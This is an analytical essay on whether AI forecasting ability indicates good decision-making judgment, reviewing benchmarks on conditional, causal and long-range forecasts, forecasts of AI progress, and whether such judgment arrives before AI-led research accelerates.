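Tournament questions are usually about what will happen. A decision-maker has to predict what would happen under each option, often years ahead, and then choose. Accuracy at the first kind of prediction doesn't guarantee accuracy at the second. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models' forecasting ability varies a lot with what researchers ask and how they ask it. Results have been much more mixed on tests closer to real decisions than in the contests where AI tied with elite forecasters.

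### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander finds these forecasts more exciting than ordinary ones because they bear directly on policy. A city council, for example, could compare forecasts of crime with and without a cut to the police budget.

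Prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund everyone's money when the condition doesn't come true. AI forecasters don't have this problem, and FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a decision maker. Alexander's example is a forecast, made in 2025, of whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. A bad economy under a Republican president could help the Democrats win and then continue. The invented numbers below assume that the economy in 2025 is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the election has no effect on the economy.

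| Economy in 2025 | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027 if Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027 if Republicans win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Good | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The Democrats win 60% of the time overall, and in two-thirds of those cases the economy was already bad. The correct conditional forecasts of a bad economy in 2027 are:

- If Democrats win: (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 53%
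- If Republicans win: (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 32.5%

A voter could easily conclude that electing Democrats raises the risk by about 21 percentage points, when in this example it makes no difference. A causal forecast is about what the election itself would change, which here means comparing the two results within a single row, where the starting economy is the same.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI could do this on a large scale by making a separate forecast for every combination of relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for AI. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works. The forecaster also has to pick the right factors. Leaving out a common cause leaves the estimate biased, and including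 something the election changes, such as tax policy in 2027, hides part of the election's effect.

Real events provide only half of the evidence needed to check forecasts of how the economy would do under each party, because after the election nobody can see what it would have done if the other party had won.

### How models handle conditional questions

Around late 2025, the institute tested AI on conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the models didn't seem to fully understand the concept. The researchers expect gradual improvement instead of a sudden jump. They think AI is still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but they would not guess how it compares with an average smart person.

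*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested different prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions. One prompt, which superforecasters had written around conditional odds ratios, worsened Brier scores by about 0.023. No other prompt in the experiment had a statistically significant effect. The models included GPT-4o and o1-mini, so newer ones may do better with it.

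To get around the missing half of the evidence, the institute turned to simulated worlds, which researchers can replay as often as they like. Alexander described its work with Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, as a way to collect preliminary data. The institute published results the same month. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 models as follows:

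1. Five computer-controlled civilizations play a game to turn 60, and the researchers save it.
2. They write a report on each civilization's position and history.
3. They play the rest of the game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 300 of those runs, its true probability is about 30%.
4. A model reads the report and gives a probability. The researchers then reveal one fact about what happens later, and the model revises its forecast.

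Because the researchers know the true probabilities, they can measure each forecast's error directly, without the noise that comes from a single outcome.

When the new fact should have moved a forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction about nine times out of ten. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that their revised forecasts were, on average, no better than their original ones. All 24 models did worse than a simple rule that ignored the new fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games. The rule's average squared error was 0.064, compared with 0.119 for the models.

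No model beat a rule of this kind on ordinary Freeciv questions either, so these results don't show that conditionals are the main problem. Freeciv may be hard to forecast from a written report, which leaves out much of the saved game. In a simulated city, 17 of the 24 models did beat the equivalent rule on ordinary questions. The researchers ran all the models at the lowest reasoning effort they could set, so the models might do better at a higher setting.

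Lee and colleagues used a disease simulator to test models' causal forecasts. They told the models that on day 21 of an epidemic, 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a highly effective vaccine, and asked how many new infections would follow. All 23 models with complete answers did much better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But when the researchers asked about the same epidemics without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat textbook equations that used only the numbers in the report. An AI agent that can run code could use those equations itself, so this weakness may be easy to fix.

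Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, found a similar pattern in a separate set of Freeciv games. They changed one thing in a saved game, such as a civilization's treasury or its attitude to a rival, and asked 11 models to predict the effect. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size less accurately than a baseline that always predicted no effect. The models also changed their forecasts about as much after a trivial edit as after a real one.

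Making a decision often requires knowing the size of a policy's effect as well as its direction. Nearly everyone agrees that hiring more police officers costs money and that some policies reduce crime. The argument is usually about whether the reduction is large enough to be worth the cost.

### Do better forecasters give better advice?

Li and colleagues also tested advice directly. An AI agent played Freeciv and made a plan, which it either reviewed alone or revised with advice from one of four models. The researchers played out each plan four times for 20 turns, in 36 worlds. The percentages below show how far each adviser got from a simple baseline toward the best achievable score on three kinds of test.

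| Adviser | Ordinary forecasts | Inferring hidden facts | Predicting the effects of changes | Gain in game score over self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |

The best forecaster of the four gave the worst advice. The gains from advice tracked the ability to infer hidden facts, such as how aggressive a rival is, much more closely than they tracked forecasting accuracy. In one game, the agent had misread a conditional chance of losing a city as a certainty. Claude Opus 5 corrected the mistake and told the agent to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

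Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, and they didn't differ much in forecasting ability. But hardly anyone else has tested the link between forecasting and advice. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combines AI forecasts with those from other sources, cautions that the improvements it reports are in forecasting accuracy, "not downstream decision quality."

### Long-range forecasts

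Many decisions about AI depend on events that are years away, and almost no AI forecasts over such periods can be scored yet. GPT-4 entered its first Metaculus tournament in July 2023, so a five-year forecast made that month won't be due for scoring until July 2028. ForecastBench includes some forecasts up to ten years ahead, but it began only in 2024.

The evidence on human forecasters goes back further but is also largely inconclusive. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four platforms, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they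 were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Such a match shows that forecasts were calibrated but doesn't show how informative they were.

Simulations can produce long-range results immediately. In an earlier paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim* for short, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) asked nine models to forecast events in Freeciv games 30 to 210 turns ahead. The models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at the shortest range to 0.264 at the longest, which is worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

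More capable models can make worse forecasts than less capable ones. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the first 60 steps of 50 simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure reversed the growth, and asked them to forecast a range of values for later dates. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, where −1 would mean that the most capable model was the least accurate and so on down the list. When the growth before a similar crash was linear, more capable models made better forecasts.

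The stronger models were better at recognizing exponential growth but then extended it too far. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasts of COVID-19 cases, US house prices before the 2008 crash and hyperinflation. In forecasting late-1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were roughly seven million times too high.

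Yes-or-no questions hide this kind of error. If a model is certain that prices will pass a threshold and they don't, it gets the same Brier score whether it expected them to pass it by a little or by a factor of a million. When the researchers turned the Freeciv models' numeric forecasts into yes-or-no ones, the more capable models again scored better. A ranking based only on yes-or-no questions could therefore lead people to choose the wrong model for a long-range numeric forecast.

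The finding has limits. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation data because the growth had ended abruptly, though the pattern also appeared in 35 seasons of US measles records not selected this way. Telling the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases reversed the effect, but telling them the subject did not help with hyperinflation. In the institute's November tests, more capable models did better on numeric Freeciv questions at every range, up to 150 turns.

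Those tests also found an apparently opposite error. On the measles data, the true number of cases 20 weeks ahead was above the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, when it should have been about 25%. Both findings can be true because this one measures how often forecasts are too low, while the other depends heavily on a few forecasts that are far too high. Either way, the models' long-range estimates were poor guides to how large an epidemic might become.

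People are already asking AI for long-range forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's system about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard where leading models estimate the risk of various catastrophes every week, and how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

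The dashboard's estimates concern rare events, and all 24 models in the simulated city overestimated the chance of such events. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The dashboard's models can search the web, which may help, but nobody can yet tell whether their estimates are several times too high. Week-to-week changes in the estimates may be more informative than their level, as long as the bias stays about the same.

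### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is one of the most important subjects for forecasters to get right, because decisions about AI depend heavily on how fast it will improve. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, that September.

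Todd compares a number of earlier forecasts with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
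| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what the leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. This is a serious problem for using general forecasting accuracy as a sign of good judgment about AI, because the people with the best records on other subjects did worse than people with weaker records who knew more about the field. Todd's comparison is informal, though, and covers only some of the forecasts.

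Forecasters disagree about why this happened, and some experts told Alexander that there is no problem to explain. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. The misses in the table also have a common cause. If AI progress speeds up, benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rise together, so a long list of errors may be one error. But bad luck is a less convincing explanation if the same thing happens every year.

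Another explanation is that good forecasters usually expect unusual trends to slow down, a habit that works well elsewhere but fails here. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable at the time, but the faster trend continued.

Older forecasts show that caution can lead to large errors when growth compounds. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares superforecasters' forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

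| Yearly growth | Superforecasters | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Spending on the largest training runs | 6% to 11% | 34% to 91% |

The efficiency figures are converted from powers of ten. Over six years, the superforecasters' highest rates give about a 30-fold increase in spending and efficiency combined, compared with about 105-fold for Epoch's lowest rates.

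Todd also admits misreading benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that still fails nearly every problem may be only a few doublings away from solving most of them. Company leaders may simply have had the advantage of seeing model results that the public couldn't.

If forecasters underestimated AI because of bad luck, their future errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates. If they were too cautious about trends, they can correct this, and Todd reports that forecasts made after fixing these mistakes in late 2025 were more accurate. Forecasters also did not underestimate everything about AI, since most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

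Nardo (2026) warns in *Forecasting alpha is running out* against simply trusting the people who predicted AI progress correctly. Many of them did it by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, which doesn't work for politics or culture. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots and AI agents but wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has been roughly right about technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026. If Nardo is right that politics will increasingly decide how AI goes, policymakers will need people or systems that can forecast both technology and politics.

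### Picking ventures and choosing experiments

Business decisions are another way to test judgment. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 US technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. AI models compared every project with every other one, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers used these 870 comparisons to build a full ranking for each model. The human participants were 346 managers, who made the same kind of comparison, and three investors with MBAs, who ranked all the projects under supervision and without technology. The models' training data ended before the projects launched, so they couldn't have memorized the results.

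| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 0.04 to 0.45 | About 60% for the best |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | About 79% |

Several other leading models scored above 0.60. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) reports that combining human and AI rankings was less accurate than using the AI alone, which the researchers call the "augmentation trap." By contrast, the system that Halawi's team built in 2024 was less accurate than a forecasting crowd, but combining its forecasts with the crowd's was more accurate than using the crowd's alone. Human input is probably more useful when people have information that the model lacks.

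The study's 870 comparisons all depend on the same 30 results, so they are less decisive than their number might suggest. With only 30 projects, the 95% interval around a rank correlation of 0.74 is roughly 0.5 to 0.87. Picking the best of many models after seeing the results also inflates the correlation. All the managers came from an online survey panel, and Csaszar told Smelser that strategy has no recognized champion for AI to beat, as Garry Kasparov was in chess.

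The task was also still a forecast, since the researchers supplied the options and the measure of success, and the evaluators only predicted which projects would raise more money. An investor would also have to decide whether the price was right, how much to risk and whether the business should exist.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to a choice of action. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, models chose which experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results. A fixed coding agent did the programming, which separated judgment about what to try from coding skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts.

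The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold lead over the best human attempts is about 1.2 doublings, so if progress was steady, AI matched those attempts three to four months before Opus 5.5, around the middle of 2026. AI also matched superforecasters at roughly that time.

This is some of the best evidence that AI can make good choices when no procedure gives the answer. But it comes from a field where the results of a choice arrive quickly and are easy to measure, so it doesn't show that AI would be equally good at choosing a policy. Better choices of experiments also speed up AI research, which is on the "building" side of Forethought's distinction, and could shorten the time available for deciding how to use the results.

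### Whether forecasting measures anything special

Forecasting scores are most useful as an indicator if they contain information about judgment that other AI tests don't. Much of what forecasting scores measure seems to be general ability. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the models' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Smelser reports that success in the venture study was related to scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of broad academic knowledge. De Neufville doubted language models were the right tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights, but dropped that objection once they began solving important open problems in mathematics.

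If one general ability lies behind both forecasting and judgment, the two will rise together even when neither reveals anything specific about the other. In the simplest case, where everything else that affects them is unrelated, their correlation is:

forecasting with judgment = (forecasting with general ability) × (judgment with general ability)

Suppose forecasting has a correlation of 0.86 with general ability, judgment has a correlation of 0.70 with it, and the two are related only through general ability. Forecasting and judgment will then have a correlation of about 0.60. Someone who already knew a model's general ability would learn nothing more about its judgment from its forecasting score, even though that correlation would look like good support for using forecasting as an indicator.

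Forecasting would add something if the correlation turned out to be higher, say 0.75. The correlation that remains after accounting for general ability would then be:

(0.75 − 0.60) ÷ √((1 − 0.86²) × (1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.41

Nobody has a measure of AI judgment broad enough for this calculation. Lee and colleagues did the calculation with other forecasting tests instead, and even there the extra information is uncertain.

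| ForecastBench-Sim compared with | Correlation | After accounting for general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus FutureEval | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Prophet Arena, a benchmark of live market questions | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench | 0.37 | −0.25 |

The 95% intervals for all three figures in the last column include zero, so these tests may have nothing in common beyond general ability. Li and colleagues argue that their Freeciv benchmark measures something specific to forecasting, because its correlations with three forecasting leaderboards (0.79 to 0.95) are higher than its correlation with a general index (0.76). But each of those comparisons covers only four to six models, and the pooled correlation is 0.73, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

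Correlations like these also come from comparing weak models with strong ones. Newer models are better at almost everything, so nearly any two tests will produce similar rankings. Such correlations are little help to someone choosing among a few leading models, as the Freeciv advisers illustrate.

In the Good Judgment Project, the accuracy of human forecasters partly reflected their general reasoning ability. But those who updated their forecasts frequently also tended to be more accurate, and an ordinary reasoning test wouldn't measure that habit.

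If AI abilities share a strong general factor, judgment would tend to improve along with coding and mathematics, so there would be less reason to worry that it will lag far behind them. Forecasting scores would also be less valuable as an early warning, because a general index is available sooner and covers more models. Forecasting would still be a useful check on whether general ability extends to messy real events.

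### What experts think beating superforecasters would mean

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Respondents predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, but disagreed about what that would mean.

Many superforecasters said that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as those about weather, sports and finance, but struggles with geopolitics, where data are sparse and context matters more. Others thought AI would eventually win partly by luck, because developers can keep entering new systems against the same human score, and one wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Another expected the last improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI because it requires excellent calibration,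 knowing when not to be confident, and handling many strange kinds of question. On that view, beating the superforecasters would be a strong sign that an AI has several qualities people want in an adviser.

Good Judgment highlights the skeptical answers, which suit its business, but later results only partly support them. AI has also matched the superforecasters on market questions, so abundant data probably isn't the whole explanation. The concern about repeated attempts is harder to dismiss, because the leaderboard had 273 entries by August. The Federal Reserve test, in which the AI system relied on market prices, also fits the view that AI is weaker at noticing when the usual sources are wrong.

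### Parts of judgment that accuracy can't measure

Another of Alexander's examples is a government deciding whether to require COVID-19 vaccination. Forecasts can cover how many deaths from the disease a mandate would prevent and how many deaths from myocarditis, a rare side effect, it would cause. Suppose two health ministers accept a forecast that the mandate would prevent 500 deaths, mostly among old people, and cause five among young men. One minister imposes it, but the other refuses, believing that a government should not force anyone to take even a small risk of death for the sake of others.

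Both ministers would get the same Brier score whatever happened next, because they agree about the consequences. They disagree about how much personal freedom matters and how to weigh deaths a government causes against deaths it fails to prevent, so no later event will show which of them was right.

The same is true of deciding how much risk is acceptable, whose interests count and who should have the final say. An AI system could forecast which option the public would accept, and researchers could score that forecast. But the public has sometimes accepted terrible policies, so even a perfect forecast of its reaction wouldn't settle what the government should do.

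Accuracy scores miss other parts of judgment for more practical reasons. A forecaster gets no credit for noticing a danger nobody has asked about, or for thinking of a better alternative to a vaccine mandate, such as paying people to get vaccinated. Researchers could test these abilities in other ways, for example by asking experts to compare options from people and AI systems without knowing who proposed them. Experts can also assess how well an AI system argues about values, but their ratings will partly reflect their own values.

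## Judging whether useful judgment is arriving in time

Whether AI's help comes in time depends on what it has to precede. People who worry about this tend to have one of these events in mind:

- AI takes over most AI research, and progress becomes too fast for people to follow.
- A company builds an AI system that it can't safely manage.
- A company or government makes a particular decision, such as whether to delay a training run or release a model.

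These events could be years apart, so a tool that is too late for one may be early for another.

A tool also doesn't become useful on the day it becomes accurate. Somebody has to test it, and decision makers have to trust it enough to act on what it tells them:

spare time = time until the event − time until AI is good enough − time to test and adopt it

The last term can be large. For example, the public learned of the bots' spring 2026 tie with the Pros about four months after the tournament ended.

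### AI-led research and the decisions of late 2026

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development |
| April to July | The best AI systems statistically tied with elite human forecasters |
| August | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development |
| November 10 | Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress |
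| November 30 | Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model |

The research shares come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models rated who led the work, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the rise over six months is too large to dismiss.

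Two figures are too few to establish when Claude will lead more than half of the work. A straight line through them reaches 50% in about February 2027. An S-curve, the usual shape when a new technology displaces an old one, reaches it in October 2026, which has already passed. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly almost fully automated by the end of that year.

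AI forecasting matched elite humans between three months and a year before these dates. Testing and adoption take up a few of those months, which leaves between nothing and perhaps half a year before AI does most of Anthropic's research.

AI research may also keep speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which included interviews with about 15 employees. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up so far. But its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and the low end would mean almost no speed-up. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

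Even specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Anyone planning to adopt AI advice shortly before research accelerates should allow for the possibility that experts will notice the acceleration late.

Anthropic's threshold shows how hard it is to date even an event that a company has defined in advance. Its safety policy counts the threshold as met if AI either has dramatically sped up progress or is likely to. In its securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's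 models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration."

If the threshold was the event that judgment had to precede, AI forecasting either arrived a few months early or tied with it.

### What a six-week delay was worth

Anthropic's choice to delay a training run is a good example of a decision that AI advice might have improved. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because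 leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both assessments could be right, since the delay may hurt a company's business a lot while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. But someone deciding whether to repeat the delay would need to know which effect matters more and how much safety work the extra time allowed.

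These are questions about what would happen under each option, and in November experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at such questions. So the most useful kind of AI judgment for this decision had not clearly arrived.

No similar calendar exists for the first AI system that its developer can't safely manage. METR agreed with Anthropic that automated research by Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but that doesn't show how much time remains. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because even with AI helping, researchers are not "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If that is right, accurate forecasts in 2026 are early enough to help people plan those years, but the slower development would still be necessary.

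### Has forecasting led other kinds of judgment?

The results so far put forecasting ahead of some kinds of judgment and level with others.

| Skill | How AI compared with people |
|---|---|
| Ranking new ventures by money raised | A 2025 model beat managers and three investors |
| Tournament forecasting | Tied with elite forecasters between April and July 2026 |
| Choosing AI experiments | Probably matched the best of 24 experts' attempts around mid-2026 |
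| Conditional forecasting | Still behind top superforecasters in November 2026, in experts' opinion |
| Designing new AI evaluations | Produced nothing METR's staff found useful in November 2026 |

The venture result doesn't clearly show that AI became good at another skill before forecasting. The human evaluators weren't an elite group, and by October 2025 off-the-shelf models were also better than the public at forecasting.

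Anthropic ran a more direct test of research judgment, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes:

1. It found 129 moments, in real work from January to March 2026, when one of its researchers had taken a detour that sent the session off course.
2. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next.
3. Another Claude, which could see how the session eventually turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

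The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The comparisons covered 129 moments, so the increase is probably more than luck. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice could have been better. The models won only about 20% of the time on 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice.

Together these results suggest that the models were still behind. Suppose the April model wins 64% of the time when a researcher goes wrong and 20% when the researcher does well. It would win half of all comparisons only if researchers went wrong about two-thirds of the time:

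0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%

Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that. Claude also judged Claude's suggestions, which may have raised the models' scores, although the low score on strong moves suggests that the judge wasn't simply favoring them.

AI therefore seems to have gone from below the human level at picking the next step in AI research in April to near it by the middle of the year, at about the same time as it reached parity in forecasting. Someone watching forecasting scores would have had little or no warning. Forecasting parity did come before parity in conditional forecasting and designing evaluations, with a lead of at least four months so far. The full lag won't be known until AI catches up on those tasks, and even then one completed example would be a weak basis for predicting the next.

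### If AI speeds up every skill, or only some

AI's help with research could shorten or lengthen the wait for good judgment. Suppose that at the old pace AI would become dangerously capable at checkable work, such as coding and well-specified research, in 12 months, and good enough to advise people about the danger in 24. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the pace of checkable work from today. The last column converts AI's progress during the gap into months at the old pace.

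| What speeds up | Dangerous capability | Good advice | Gap | Progress in checkable work during the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months | 12 months' worth |
| Everything, twofold | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months | 12 months' worth |
| Only checkable work, twofold | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 months | 36 months' worth |

If AI improves twice as fast at both checkable work and judgment, the gap between them halves but the order stays the same. AI gets just as far ahead before good advice arrives, and people have half as long to prepare. If only checkable work doubles in speed, the gap grows by half, and AI makes three times as much progress during it. Judgment would then have to improve at least a third faster than before to keep the gap from growing beyond 12 months.

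Slow adoption makes things worse even when judgment and checkable work speed up equally, because committees and legislatures don't speed up with AI. If testing and adopting the advice takes six months at either pace, the gap is 18 months without a speed-up and 12 months with one. But checkable work makes 24 months' worth of progress in those 12 months, compared with 18 without the speed-up.

Present evidence falls somewhere between the two cases. Claude Opus 4 made the code that trains a small model run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But in April 2026, Mythos Preview still seemed worse than researchers at choosing the next step in an investigation. The two tests don't share a scale, so their rates of progress can't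 be compared.

Choosing experiments probably fits the equal case fairly well, because results come back quickly and AI has been improving at it fast. Advice about laws, treaties or the pace of AI development probably fits the lopsided case better, because its results take years to appear and are hard to interpret.

One argument for optimism is that AI can't take over AI research without good research judgment, so judgment would have to arrive before the most dangerous acceleration. Computer scientists call a version of this Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. At Anthropic, Claude already writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

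The limit is too loose to offer much protection. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of research work. If it were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, research could go 20 times as fast with people still making every important choice. Anthropic also argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which needs few great insights. Research judgment also differs from judgment about what research to allow, so an AI system could be excellent at choosing the experiment that most improves the next model but poor at advising whether anyone should build that model yet.

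### Cheap forecasts and tools for better reasoning

The strongest reason for hope is how cheap AI forecasts have become. In the summer of 2026, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The AI systems almost immediately gave about the same answer as an expert, though agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right, and nobody will know until 2040.

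Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander notes. That limits them to a few very important questions. For $8,000, an organization could ask FutureSearch's system roughly 1,000 questions, nearly enough to cover every combination of ten yes-or-no factors in a causal forecast. Even if AI forecasting never rose above the human level, its low cost would bring expert forecasts to small charities, local governments and individual voters.

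Other proposals aim at judgment more broadly. Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for estimation and forecasting, argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that developers could build systems for strategic questions, such as which companies should replace their chief executives or how a foundation should divide its money. Gooen points out that AI has become good at some things that are hard to check even within coding, such as making code simple and easy to maintain. He suggests several ways to test strategic ability without waiting years for results:

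- ask the system to predict what a particular expert would conclude after long deliberation, then have the expert deliberate
- have it play strategy games such as *Civilization*
- check its arguments for contradictions and factual errors
- see whether its conclusions change when a larger model or more computing time produces them

In a comment, Gooen also suggests recording an AI system's recommended strategy today and having a much more trusted AI grade it in ten years. The grade would come too late to help with the next few decisions, but a promise to grade the advice could discourage developers from building systems that merely sound persuasive.

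Lukas Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, tentatively favors developing tools of this kind before tools for building more powerful technology. Forethought's later *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers how AI that can do research might build better reasoning tools, which would reverse the lopsided case. If AI labor becomes cheap, a government or foundation could use a lot of it to develop tests and tools for judgment, which companies may neglect because coding tools are easier to sell. But money can't make a ten-year policy finish sooner, so this should help most where the main obstacle is a shortage of good tests.

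Gooen expects progress to be gradual and useful at each step, much as driver assistance was useful long before self-driving cars. He guessed that both the technical ability and the trust might take about three years to develop, even if AI transforms the world within five. His post appeared in early 2025, so that would be early 2028, after Todd's date for nearly automated AI research. The guess could easily be wrong, but it shows that trust can come too late even on a reasonable schedule and with the technology ready in time.

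### Why good advice might not help

Accurate advice doesn't help people who ignore it. Alexander also asked the AI systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He had what he calls an "uh oh" moment, but decided the question was unlike those AI forecasters are good at and kept hoping for the treaty. He admits this looks bad in an essay about other people being too stubborn to trust AI.

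His reason was still fair. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, most tests of AI forecasters cover much shorter periods, and no past treaty closely resembles this one. But almost every important decision about AI is unusual in some way, so people could use the same reason to reject any unwelcome forecast.

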